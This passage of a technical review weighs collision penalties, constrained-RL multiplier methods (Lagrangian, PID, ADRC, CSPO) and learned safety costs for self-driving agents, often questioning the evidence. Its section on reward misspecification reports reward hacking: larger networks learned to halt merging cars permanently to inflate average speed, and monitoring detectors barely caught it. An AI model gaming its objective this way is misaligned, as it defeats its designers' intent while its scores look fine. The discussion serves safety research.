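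The second part uses the same closeness formula as Driver but calculates the clearances from stopping distances, so the required distance depends on speed, which it does not in Driver. The calculation follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for the smallest safe distance between vehicles in the worst case. For a stationary obstacle, it assumes that the car accelerates at 6 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds before it reacts, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The lengthways clearance is then 2.7 metres at 2 metres per second, 5.7 metres at 4 and 9.7 metres at 6.

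For vehicles on crossing paths, the second part uses time to collision instead. The penalty starts when the time drops below 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. If several vehicles are near, only the one with the highest risk counts.

The drawback of this design is that it needs more constants. The paper lists 21 for the whole reward, and 15 of them belong to the risk penalty: two clearances, three exponents, six limits on acceleration and braking, a reaction time, a time-to-collision threshold and two weights. Abouelazm and colleagues chose values close to those in RSS, which gives many of these constants a physical meaning, unlike a penalty of −100 per collision. They tuned the weight on the rewards and penalties that end a drive by experiment, settling on 50.

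The cars trained in the CARLA simulator at seven intersections without traffic lights and then drove at three others. One car learned from the full reward, and another from the same reward without the risk penalty. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allowed.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk penalty | Left the road | Reached the goal |
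|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The risk penalty cut the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 40 per cent of its original value. Average speed hardly changed, so the car didn't avoid collisions by standing still.

However, an increase in cars leaving the road offsets nearly half of that gain. Counting both kinds of failure, the improvement averages about 11.5 points. Abouelazm and colleagues call the extra departures a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The penalty weights can't explain them, because leaving the road loses 50 points, as much as a collision at full speed and twice as much as one at very low speed. A more likely cause is that the new term penalises the car at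 every step for being close to vehicles and obstacles, but not for being close to the edge of the road, so the car gets early warning only of collisions.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a heavier collision penalty would have worked as well as the risk penalty. Every car trained with the same collision weight of 50, which is lenient judged by the indifference point. Reaching the goal earns up to 50 points and a collision at full speed loses 50, so on those two terms alone, driving scores higher than staying parked until the collision risk reaches 50 per cent. The results show that the risk penalty helps at this weight, but not that every weight would fail without it. The reported collision rates also don't include the spread between training runs.

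### Grading the collision itself

A designer can also grade the collision penalty itself. In the reward that Abouelazm and colleagues designed, it rises from 25 points at a standstill to 50 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second. The parking method *REAP* grades the penalty before a collision happens. At each decision, the simulator predicts the car's path over the next half second from the chosen speed and steering, and the penalty grows with the share of that path that lies in collision.

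A second term penalises the car for moving close to obstacles. It gives the car a clearance score of √D, capped at 1, where D is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. Whenever an action lowers this score, the car loses points equal to the drop. Moving from 1 metre to 0.25 metres from an obstacle loses 0.5 points, and moving away again doesn't earn them back.

The pothole problem occurs here too. One test site is a mechanical parking slot 2.1 metres wide, for a car 1.9 metres wide. Perfect parking leaves 10 centimetres on each side, so the car loses about 0.68 points for clearance even when it enters straight. A gap that small would be a near miss on a street, but the car cannot park in this slot without it. The penalty is tolerable because successful parking earns a high reward, so the weights still matter after the designer has graded the penalty.

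In simulation with ordinary parking slots, the full method collided in 11.5 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 15.0 per cent without the graded collision penalty and to 16.5 per cent without the clearance term. If each version had 200 trials, as in the paper's main comparison, both differences could be due to chance. The success rate fell from 83.5 to 73.5 per cent without the clearance term, which is stronger evidence that the term helps.

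Other parts of the system mattered much more. Without the extra training tasks that taught the car to recognise obstacles and parking slots, collisions rose to 71.5 per cent. A well-graded penalty can't help a car avoid an obstacle it doesn't detect. On a real vehicle, the full method collided in 5 to 25 per cent of trials, depending on the site, with only 20 trials at each.

### Three kinds of fault, and shifts that come with capability

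*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) directly compared wrong weights with wrong measures. The researchers built nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulators, which covered road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each faulty reward, then measured how well the agents did on a known true reward that expressed what the researchers wanted.

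They distinguish three kinds of fault:

- **Misweighting.** The reward has the right terms but the wrong balance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- **Wrong concept.** The reward measures something else in place of what the designer wants, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- **Narrow scope.** The reward measures the right thing in too small an area or period, such as traffic speed only near a motorway junction.

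For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the agents got better at earning the faulty one. These five were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a narrow scope. That fits the view that a wrong measure is worse than a wrong weight, but nine cases that the researchers chose themselves can't establish it. The count is also rough, because the summary table lists the misweighted reward in the Atari game as harmless, though long training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

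The clearest example is a motorway that cars join from a slip road. The designers wanted short travel times but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the slip road permanently. The more numerous cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but travel times got much worse because the stopped cars never arrived.

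In a made-up example, 18 cars are on the motorway and two want to join. If both merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If both stop, the other 18 travel at 25, and the average over all 20 is 22.5. Doubling the weight on average speed doubles both scores, so stopping still scores higher. A penalty for harsh acceleration doesn't help either, because stationary cars don't accelerate and the others brake less. Stopping scores better on every term, so the objective has to measure travel time.

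In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Unlike the switches in a weight sweep, these jumps happened with the reward weights fixed, as the researchers enlarged the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The highest-scoring policy stayed the same, and the larger networks came closer to it. In separate checks, the true reward also tended to fall when agents had longer training, finer control of their actions or more accurate observations.

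Ordinary testing may not reveal the fault in advance. In most cases, the faulty and true rewards rose and fell together across test runs, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference. The researchers also tested three automatic detectors, which compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller network known to behave acceptably. For the motorway reward based on speed, the detectors rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one in 53, 55 and 71 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50.

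A penalty can therefore look well tuned only because the network is too weak to exploit its flaws. Weight sweeps take a lot of compute, so an engineer might run them with a small network and then train a larger one with the best weight. If the reward measures the wrong thing, the larger network may drive worse with the same penalty.

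## Does adjusting the penalty automatically remove the tuning?

If an algorithm adjusts the penalty weight during training, the engineer doesn't have to find the weight by hand. But the algorithm has its own settings, and choosing them badly can leave the policy unsafe for most of its training or too cautious to be useful. The engineer also still has to define the safety cost and decide how much of it to allow.

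The usual procedure, the Lagrangian method, repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while to maximise R − λC.
2. Drive with it and measure its average safety cost C.
3. Move the multiplier λ by a learning rate η times the gap between the cost and the limit d, but never below zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

With a limit of 5 and a learning rate of 0.5, a measured cost of 7 raises the multiplier λ by 1, and a cost of 3 lowers it by 1. λ stops changing when the cost equals the limit, or settles at zero if the car stays under the limit without any penalty.

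λ is adjusted only during training, so it doesn't rise if traffic gets heavier once the car is on the road. The constrained method in the merging study coped with less cooperative drivers because it had trained among them.

### Four updates

The two made-up trade-offs from earlier show how the rule can succeed or fail. On both, costs range from 0 to 10, and the best policy's cost is 5 at λ = 6. Raising λ by 1 lowers that cost by 5 on the nearly straight trade-off but by only 1 on the more bent one. Suppose the limit is 5, λ starts at 5.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and training finds the best policy every time.

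| Update | λ, nearly straight | Cost | λ, more bent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.50 | 7.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 4.88 | 10 | 5.88 | 5.13 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 0 | 5.94 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 10 | 5.97 | 5.03 |

The cost settles at the limit on the bent trade-off, but on the nearly straight one λ overshoots, first one way and then further the other. From then on, the car alternates between the boldest and most cautious policies. The cost over each cycle averages exactly 5, so an engineer who looks only at the average will think the method has worked.

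If the cost drops by s for each one-point increase in λ, every update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. The error shrinks only if η is below 2/s. This limit is 0.4 for the nearly straight trade-off and 2 for the bent one. The steep response that makes a fixed weight hard to choose therefore also narrows the range of usable learning rates.

The automatic rule still saves the engineer some tuning. On the nearly straight trade-off, a fixed weight has to lie between 5.8 and 6.2 to keep the cost between 4 and 6. With the automatic rule, any learning rate below 0.4 eventually brings the cost into that range, and the engineer never needs to know that the right weight is 6. A learning rate of 0.1 works for both trade-offs, though it needs 22 updates on the bent one to remove 90 per cent of the error.

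No learning rate helps if training can produce only two policies, a bold one with a cost of 10 and a cautious one with a cost of 0. With a limit of 4, λ stays near 6, and the car is bold in about 40 per cent of the rounds and cautious in the rest. The best mixture of the two policies has the same proportions, but an engineer who keeps only the last policy gets either the bold one, which exceeds the limit, or the cautious one.

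### Correcting for delay

Real training moves the policy only a little between updates to the penalty weight λ, which causes a different kind of oscillation. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The penalty is therefore heaviest just as the cost reaches the limit, when the policy no longer needs correcting. The policy then becomes too cautious, and λ takes a long time to come down.

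Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw this pattern in simulated robots, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Control engineers know it from badly tuned integral controllers, which respond to the running total of past errors. The Lagrangian rule is such a controller. For a limit that the cost has to meet exactly, the policy's parameters x follow the equation of a damped oscillator:

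ẍ + Aẋ + α · g(x) · ∇g = 0

Here g is the cost minus the limit, ∇g is its gradient, α is the multiplier's learning rate, and the dots stand for rates of change during training. The damping A comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. If both are nearly linear in x, A is small and does little to damp the oscillation.

Stooke and colleagues replace the rule with a PID controller, which sets the multiplier from three terms:

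λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

- **Proportional:** Δ is the current cost minus the limit. This term reacts at once and disappears when the excess does.
- **Integral:** I is the running total of Δ, kept at zero or above. It does the work of the old rule and removes any excess that persists.
- **Derivative:** ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

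Suppose the cost limit is 25, the running total of cost above the limit is 20, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05. If the cost rises from 30 to 40, the three terms are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50, so the penalty λ is 1.15. If the cost then drops to 20, the terms are −0.10, 0.30 and 0, and λ falls to 0.20. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 0.35 to 0.30.

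In the oscillator equation, a proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, which can't reduce the damping. The derivative term isn't guaranteed to preserve the damping, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

The tests used Safety Gym, mostly with a four-legged, 12-joint robot that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the integral term alone, a low gain K_I produced long, large swings in cost. A high K_I removed those swings but made the penalty weight λ jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The usable values on this task therefore spanned a roughly thousandfold range, which is good evidence against extreme sensitivity. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

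However, the proportional term corrects for delay, not for a response that is too steep. On the nearly straight trade-off with full retraining, a K_I of 0.1 works well alone, but adding a K_P above 0.15 makes λ swing more and more widely.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy under a given limit stays the same, but the matching λ becomes ten times as large, so the designer must also multiply its starting value and all three gains by 10. When Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards of a simple navigation task up and down by 10 without changing the gains, training differed greatly between the scales. They fixed this with the same rescaling of the cost term that Spoor and colleagues later used in their sweep, and training then looked nearly the same across the hundredfold range.

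### A learning rate in place of a weight

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate of the multiplier, λ, in two Lagrangian methods. One method used a single multiplier and was tested on a simulated car with a speed limit. The other, Feasible Actor-Critic, used a second neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each situation and was tested in MetaDrive. In both, λ oscillated and disturbed the learning curves, and a higher learning rate could make performance much worse. The effect was stronger in Feasible Actor-Critic.

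A likely reason is that the multiplier network shares its parameters across all situations, so an update that raises the penalty for a tight merge can also raise it on an open road. Some situations also have no safe action, for instance when another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind. The right multiplier there is infinite, so the network keeps raising its output. Zhang and colleagues (2022) advise keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's, and used 0.00001 and 0.0003 respectively.

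Their alternative method, Unrolling Safety Layer, returns to a fixed weight, κ. It applies the exact penalty described earlier to the predicted cost, then corrects any proposed action that still looks unsafe in up to 20 small steps. As the theory predicts, training on both the speed-limit task and MetaDrive was unsafe with a small κ, but the learning curves were almost identical once κ was large enough.

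The correction stage probably makes the exact value of κ matter less, because it can fix mistakes left by the penalty stage. On a task where a four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit, 5.05 per cent of steps were unsafe with the penalty alone, compared with 0.63 per cent with both stages. Zhang and colleagues still recommend trying several values of κ for the best performance, so some search remains, though it does not have to be precise.

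Their driving results, averaged over five training runs, show how the approaches compare. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method in MetaDrive | Return | Time steps with a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| No safety cost | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 3.81% ± 0.51 |
| One adjusted multiplier | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 1.85% ± 0.98 |
| A multiplier for each situation | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66% ± 0.10 |
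| Fixed κ with action correction | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.85% ± 0.14 |

A separate multiplier for each situation made the car safest but reduced its return somewhat, and the fixed factor came close. None of the methods reached the goal of zero unsafe steps. The reward in this test also seems to have kept MetaDrive's built-in penalties for crashing and leaving the road, because Zhang and colleagues say the task would be too hard to learn without them. If so, even the automatic methods were used alongside hand-set penalties.

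### How much do the controller's gains matter?

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for PID. It varies PID's derivative gain a thousandfold on CarPush, where a simulated robot car pushes an object to a goal. Its violation rate is the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, apparently 25.

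| Derivative gain | Violation rate | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.55% | 35.28 | −1.37 |
| 0.1 | 66.00% | 46.81 | −2.26 |
| 0.01 | 67.28% | 34.67 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 99.80% | 121.45 | −0.02 |

Only the last row stands out clearly from ordinary variation. In the paper's main comparison, PID's violation rate on this task averaged 62.36 per cent with a standard deviation of 10.66, so the differences among the top three rows could easily be due to chance. The last row's rate of 99.80 per cent is 3.5 standard deviations above that average.

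A weak derivative term can't fully explain that row either, because the plain Lagrangian rule has no derivative term and its violation rate on CarPush was 46.43 per cent in the paper's other sensitivity tests. Perhaps the remaining gains suited the task badly, or the run failed. On CarButton, a harder task, the rate was about 99.8 per cent for all three gains tested, so the setting made no difference to how often the robot broke the limit.

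The replacement method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates how much of the change in cost comes from something other than λ and corrects for it. Its own gains also matter. With the same learning algorithm on CarPush, raising the gain on the current excess from 0.1 to 1 raised the violation rate from 16.25 to 86.08 per cent. This tenfold change moved the violation rate more than a thousandfold change did with PID. Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that their method is robust, mainly because most of its settings beat the PID and plain Lagrangian results they compare it with.

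### Were the comparisons fair?

A new method can look robust if its inventors tune it carefully but run older methods with poor settings. In the ADRC paper's sensitivity tests, the PID baseline on CarPush has exactly the same figures as the row with a derivative gain of 0.01. A gain of 1 gave a lower violation rate, though the robot exceeded the limit by more when it broke it. Other entries are hard to trust because, for three of the four learning algorithms, the CarPush results in the main comparison reappear in the appendix as results for a different task, CarGoal. For two of those three, the plain and PID rows are also swapped.

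*CSPO* (2026) offers another comparison, again from the inventors of a rival. The method keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a temporary extra penalty whenever the cost exceeds the limit:

effective λ = λ + α · (C − d) / (steepness of the cost)²

The steepness is how much the cost changes when the policy's parameters change. Dividing by its square makes the correction small where the steepness is high, which is where the nearly straight trade-off caused problems. The researchers tried four starting values and four learning rates for λ on a navigation task and a running task. CSPO ended with similar returns and costs for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, while 0.1 made it too cautious. The learning rate affected the path of training more than the final policy. The plain Lagrangian method was more sensitive to both settings, with larger swings in cost.

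This supports the view that the plain method is sensitive, but the paper's PID results raise doubts about the tuning. The cost limit was 25 in every task.

| Task | Plain Lagrangian: return (cost) | PID: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |

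PID did much better than the plain rule on the two running tasks but much worse on the two navigation tasks. However, Stooke and colleagues had earlier found that proportional control kept returns high on a navigation task with a more complicated robot. A likely explanation is that the PID gains in the newer test suited running but not navigation. CSPO, by contrast, had a separate α for each family of tasks, 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. A fair test would give every method the same number of trial runs on each family.

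The results for FOCOPS, the method from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, are just as mixed. The 2020 paper reports only small losses in performance across the settings it tried, which is direct evidence against strong sensitivity, although it too comes from the method's inventors. In the *CSPO* comparison, FOCOPS earned a reward of 2,871 on HalfCheetah while staying within the cost limit, well above CSPO's 2,008. On PointGoal it earned 15.6, less than the plain Lagrangian method, and broke the limit with a cost of 30.8. Small losses around a good setting on one set of tasks therefore don't rule out large losses when someone else applies the method to different tasks.

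The 2022 driving comparison may also have put the single multiplier, λ, at a disadvantage. λ started at zero and had a learning rate of 0.00001, while the fixed factor κ was 5 from the beginning. If the predicted cost exceeded the limit by 1 throughout, λ would need 500,000 updates to reach 5.

### Schedules and limits that follow the situation

A designer can also change the target instead of the controller. Early in training the cost is usually far above the limit, so the multiplier shoots up and the policy may learn only to avoid trouble. Knox and colleagues' advice to start with a small collision weight addresses the same difficulty. ADRC does it with a moving limit, which starts at the current cost and approaches the real limit smoothly. If the cost starts at 65 and isn't changing, the moving limit after t updates is

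25 + 40 · (1 + c · t) · e^(−c·t)

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the moving limit is 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50.

The schedule may help, but its speed is another setting to choose. On a navigation task with a simulated racing car, removing the moving limit raised the violation rate from 33 per cent to either 54 or 65 per cent, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. Both increases are close to the 22-point spread between runs in the main comparison. On CarPush, speeds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 gave violation rates of 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 per cent. The rate would be unlikely to rise and fall like that if it depended smoothly on speed, so most of the variation is probably noise, and a designer can't use these figures to choose a speed.

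*CSPO* also includes a schedule for α. It sets α to the fraction by which the cost exceeds the limit, up to a maximum of 1, so a cost of 35 with a limit of 25 gives an α of 0.4. This means α doesn't have to be chosen for each task. The schedule kept the robots about as safe as a fixed α did, but it didn't consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned fixed α.

Feasible Actor-Critic adapts the penalty to the situation instead of the stage of training, using a separate multiplier for each state. In principle, this lets the penalty differ between the quiet, busy and saturated junctions, which a single weight couldn't do. But no single limit on risk suits all three. The limit has to be below 1 in 10,000 to make the car refuse a gap with a risk of 1 in 10,000 at the quiet and busy junctions, and at least 2 in 10,000 to let it take the best gap at the saturated one. The limit therefore has to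 vary with the traffic, and somebody has to write or learn the rule that sets it.

### What the engineer still chooses

Each method replaces the fixed weight with a limit and some settings for the update:

| Method | Settings left besides the safety cost and its limit |
|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | starting λ, learning rate |
| PID | three gains, smoothing of the measured cost |
| ADRC | two gains, speed of the moving limit |
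| CSPO | starting λ, learning rate, α, smoothing and bounds for the steepness |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | learning rate of the multiplier network, how often it updates |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | κ, size and number of the correction steps |

Most of these settings affect how training proceeds and don't define how the car should drive. An engineer can judge them by whether the cost settles at the limit, without deciding how many seconds of delay a collision is worth, which is an advantage over a fixed weight. They still have to choose the safety cost and the limit, because both depend on a judgement about good driving that no update rule can supply.

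A limit in collisions per trip is easier to justify than a weight because people can compare it with how often human drivers crash. The audit's figures for sober drivers aged 16 and 17 imply about 75,000 km per collision. To match them on 10-kilometre trips, a car can have at most one collision in 7,500 trips. A regulator can dispute that target, and unlike a weight, it means the same thing if the engineer doubles the reward for progress or moves the car to another city.

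Such a limit is much harder to enforce in training than to state. If the engineer measures the cost over 1,000 trips between updates, a car exactly at the limit has no collision in seven batches out of eight, and λ drifts down. In the eighth, one collision makes the measured rate 7.5 times the limit, and λ jumps. Averaging over more batches steadies the measurement but delays the response, which brings back the slow oscillation. Published experiments avoid the problem by using much looser limits. MetaDrive's limit of 1, for example, allows an average of one time step of collision per drive.

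A limit of zero would remove the need to decide how much harm to accept, but the Lagrangian rule can't work properly with it. The rule lowers the penalty weight λ only when the cost is below the limit. Since the cost is never below zero, even one unlucky collision raises λ permanently. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a limit of zero on a task where a cart balances a pole, using three methods that constrain the total cost of a run. The methods either failed to improve or still had a cost above zero.

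Even a strict limit on the average can allow rare, severe events. If 99 drives are clean and one has 100 time steps of collision, the average is 1 step per drive, the same as if every car had touched something for a tenth of a second. Limits at every state are tighter, but those in the 2022 study still apply to an expected value. The predicted future cost, discounted by 0.99 per step, must be at most 0.1. A 10 per cent chance of a collision in the current step, with no further cost, satisfies this limit, although a car that is certain to have one unsafe step within the next 229 steps breaks it.

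Like a fixed penalty, a cost of 1 for every unsafe step treats scraping a bumper the same as killing a pedestrian. A designer can make a death count as much as 10,000 scrapes, but that number is another weight that somebody has to choose.

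## Do safety costs learned from people or by search do better?

Even with an automatic penalty, somebody has to define the safety cost. An engineer who can't write a formula for dangerous driving may still recognise it on a recording, so a program can learn the cost from people's judgements or from the way they drive. It can also try many costs and keep the best one. In experiments, learned costs have matched and sometimes beaten hand-made ones. But most of those experiments used simulators with the correct cost already built in, and every method leaves some numbers to set by hand.

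### Labelling parts of a drive

Chirra and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) for tasks where the designer knows the reward and the cost limit but not the safety cost. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the car drives with its current policy, and an evaluator labels segments of some of the drives, marking a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. In the second, a neural network learns from these labels which states are unsafe, and the policy trains against the resulting cost with an automatically adjusted multiplier.

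A label on a long segment doesn't show which moment was unsafe. The obvious solution is to estimate the probability that each state is safe and multiply these probabilities over the segment. Over hundreds of steps, however, the product collapses towards zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. If a state appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the ideal classifier rates it safe with probability

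g / (g + b)

The car incurs a cost of 1 in that state if the probability is below one half.

An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the ideal classifier catches every unsafe state, but it also penalises some harmless ones. Suppose the evaluator labels 100 whole drives. The car approaches a junction normally in all of them, then takes a dangerous gap in 70. The normal approach therefore appears in more unsafe drives than safe ones, so the car incurs a cost just for approaching the junction. That cost disappears only when safe drives outnumber unsafe ones.

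The learned cost therefore tends to overestimate the true cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true one, provided that the labels are consistent and cover every state. To recover some of the reward lost to this caution, they raise the cost limit by a constant, δ. Larger values of δ improved performance on a task where a robot car circles between two boundaries. But the guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the overestimate, which the designer doesn't know, so δ also has to be tuned.

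Labelling every state separately removes the overestimate. Chirra and colleagues did this in Driver, the highway simulator whose closeness cost ignores speed, because an untrained car drove so badly there that every long segment would have been unsafe and the learned cost would have been 1 everywhere. To reduce labelling, the method selects only drives with enough states unlike those already labelled. They tested three scenarios with six training runs each. The last two columns below are calculated from the maximum drive length of 100 steps.

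| Scenario | Labelled drives per run | Labels per run, at most | Time at one second per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 | 173 hours |
| Lane change | 3,511 | 351,000 | 98 hours |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 2,912 | 291,000 | 81 hours |

Cars trained with RLSF were about as safe as cars trained with the known cost, and much safer than cars trained on the reward alone. However, the labels came from a script that used the simulator's hand-written cost, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that RLSF can recover an existing cost from labels, but not that people can provide a better one.

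A perfect copy of that cost has the same faults. The script labels a car "safe" when it passes another at full speed just outside the closeness zone. A person might well have called that unsafe, and such judgements are the main reason to ask people. People would also disagree with each other and make mistakes, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with real evaluators.

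Where the learned cost is too low, training can correct it because the policy goes there and the evaluator labels what happens, but where the cost is too high, the policy stays away and never collects the labels that would correct it. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop explains why their robots became too cautious when the program kept only the most recent labels. In a car, the same loop could produce a policy that stays parked, as described earlier.

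A learned cost may carry over between vehicles better than a penalty weight. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple wheeled robot, using only information about its surroundings, then used that cost to train a four-legged robot. On the circling task, the four-legged robot had a return of 2.00 and broke the limit in 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with a return of 2.69 and 0.63 per cent of steps when it trained with the true cost. It was again more cautious with the learned cost, but nobody had to label its runs. A truck might still need a different cost from a car because it takes longer to stop.

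### Labelling whole drives

TraCeS, the method that Low and colleagues propose for cases like the pothole, needs neither the cost nor its limit. An evaluator only has to judge whether a drive has become unacceptable by a given moment, and a drive that has become unacceptable stays so. A neural network with a memory reads the drive step by step and gives each step a factor q between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the drive is still acceptable after T steps is

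q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

and the safety cost of step t is −log q_t. A step that leaves the probability unchanged costs nothing, and one that halves it costs 0.69. Because the network remembers the drive so far, a second moment outside the lane can cost more than the first.

The designer chooses d, the share of drives that must be acceptable, and the average cost per drive must stay at or below −log d. With d at 0.9, the limit is 0.105. This is stricter than requiring an average probability of 0.9. Suppose the network gives 95 drives out of 100 a probability of 1 and the other five a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.95, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The limit allows only about two of these low-probability drives in 100.

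Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with simulated robots, none in road traffic, with eight training runs per task. A script again produced the labels, this time from a hidden cost with a limit of 25. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a standard Lagrangian method that was given the true cost and limit exceeded the limit on five. But TraCeS also earned less reward than that method on 11 of the 12, so some of its safety came from extra caution.

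The choice of d seems to matter little within a sensible range. Moving it from 0.99 to 0.8 raises the limit on the learned cost 22-fold, yet the average true cost on four tasks stayed between 16 and 27. At 0.5, the true cost rose above 25 on all four. This is some of the better evidence that a designer can replace a sensitive number with a less sensitive one, although the robots did not face traffic.

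TraCeS should also take less of the evaluator's time than labelling every state. In most of the tests, the script labelled each run at regular checkpoints, every 20 steps on eight of the tasks. A person could provide all the labels for a run by marking the moment it became unacceptable. Depending on the task, the method used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs, which would take 44 to 147 hours at a minute each. With only 1,000 labelled runs, or about 17 hours' work, the average cost was still below 25 on every task, but the reward was lower. These counts exclude the labelled recordings used to train the network beforehand.

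Less precise labels take less effort to collect but are riskier. When the script gave a single label at the end of each run, the average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on two of four tasks, reaching 51 on one of them. When 5 per cent of labels were wrong, the average cost for a hopping robot rose from 18 to 34, while the other three robots stayed within the limit. With 20 per cent wrong, three of the four exceeded it. Human evaluators could easily disagree about a close pass more than 5 per cent of the time.

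Low and colleagues also ran a small test in 2026 with one human evaluator, who judged whether a simulated running robot fell over within 150 steps. In each of three training runs, the robot got no reward and learned only from 100 labelled attempts. It stayed upright in 67 per cent of test attempts with TraCeS and 50 per cent with RLSF, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference could be chance. Both methods often let the robot fall, even though a fall is much easier to judge than a dangerous overtake.

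### Learning from how people drive

Labelling isn't the only way to use people's knowledge. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for a cost function under which that driving would have been a sensible choice. A common version assumes that a driver usually takes a cheap path but sometimes a dearer one. The probability of choosing a path with cost c is

exp(−c) / (sum of exp(−cost) over all available paths)

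The program adjusts the cost function until the recorded paths become as probable as possible.

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) reported an early test on a large set of recordings. Over a year, 13 people drove a converted golf cart for more than 120 km on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers cut the recordings into more than 25,000 partly overlapping paths of about 15 metres. A neural network turned laser measurements of the ground and nearby objects into a cost for each quarter-metre square. Training lowered the cost of squares that real drivers crossed more often than the model predicted and raised the cost of those they crossed less often.

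For comparison, the researchers used the hand-designed cost already running on their vehicles. It treated a square as an obstacle if the measured heights in it varied widely or the laser couldn't see it, and it widened every obstacle to allow for the size of the vehicle. They set each cost's threshold strict enough to reject every path that led to a collision, then counted how many drivable paths it wrongly rejected. They then repeated the test with a one-degree error in the angle of one laser scanner.

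| Cost function | Drivable paths rejected | With the one-degree error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 44.1% | 97.1% |
| Learned, basic network | 47.1% | not reported |
| Learned, network with pooling | 100% | not reported |
| Learned, network combining coarse and fine detail | 20.6% | 52.5% |

The best learned cost clearly beat the hand-made one, which became almost useless when the scanner was tilted by one degree. The tilt made distant flat ground look uneven, so the hand-made cost put obstacles there. The learned cost still worked because people had driven over ground that looked like that. But only one of the three networks beat the hand-made cost in the first test, so the designer still had to find the right network. An engineer could also have corrected the scanner's angle.

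The threshold was another number to set, and it couldn't be set from the recordings because people had driven every path without a collision. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore had to create artificial paths that ran into obstacles. They could easily reject more than 95 per cent of these, but rejecting the last few meant rejecting many more drivable paths. The cost was also blurred near obstacles, because people mostly drove down the middle of the path. It covered only stationary obstacles, and a separate part of the planner handled moving people and vehicles.

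In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to city traffic but learned much less of the cost. Their planner proposes 10 to 30 paths for the next five seconds and predicts how other road users would respond to each. It scores each path on seven features, and inverse reinforcement learning sets only their weights. The features are speed, acceleration, jerk, sideways acceleration, following distance, sideways distance and predicted collisions.

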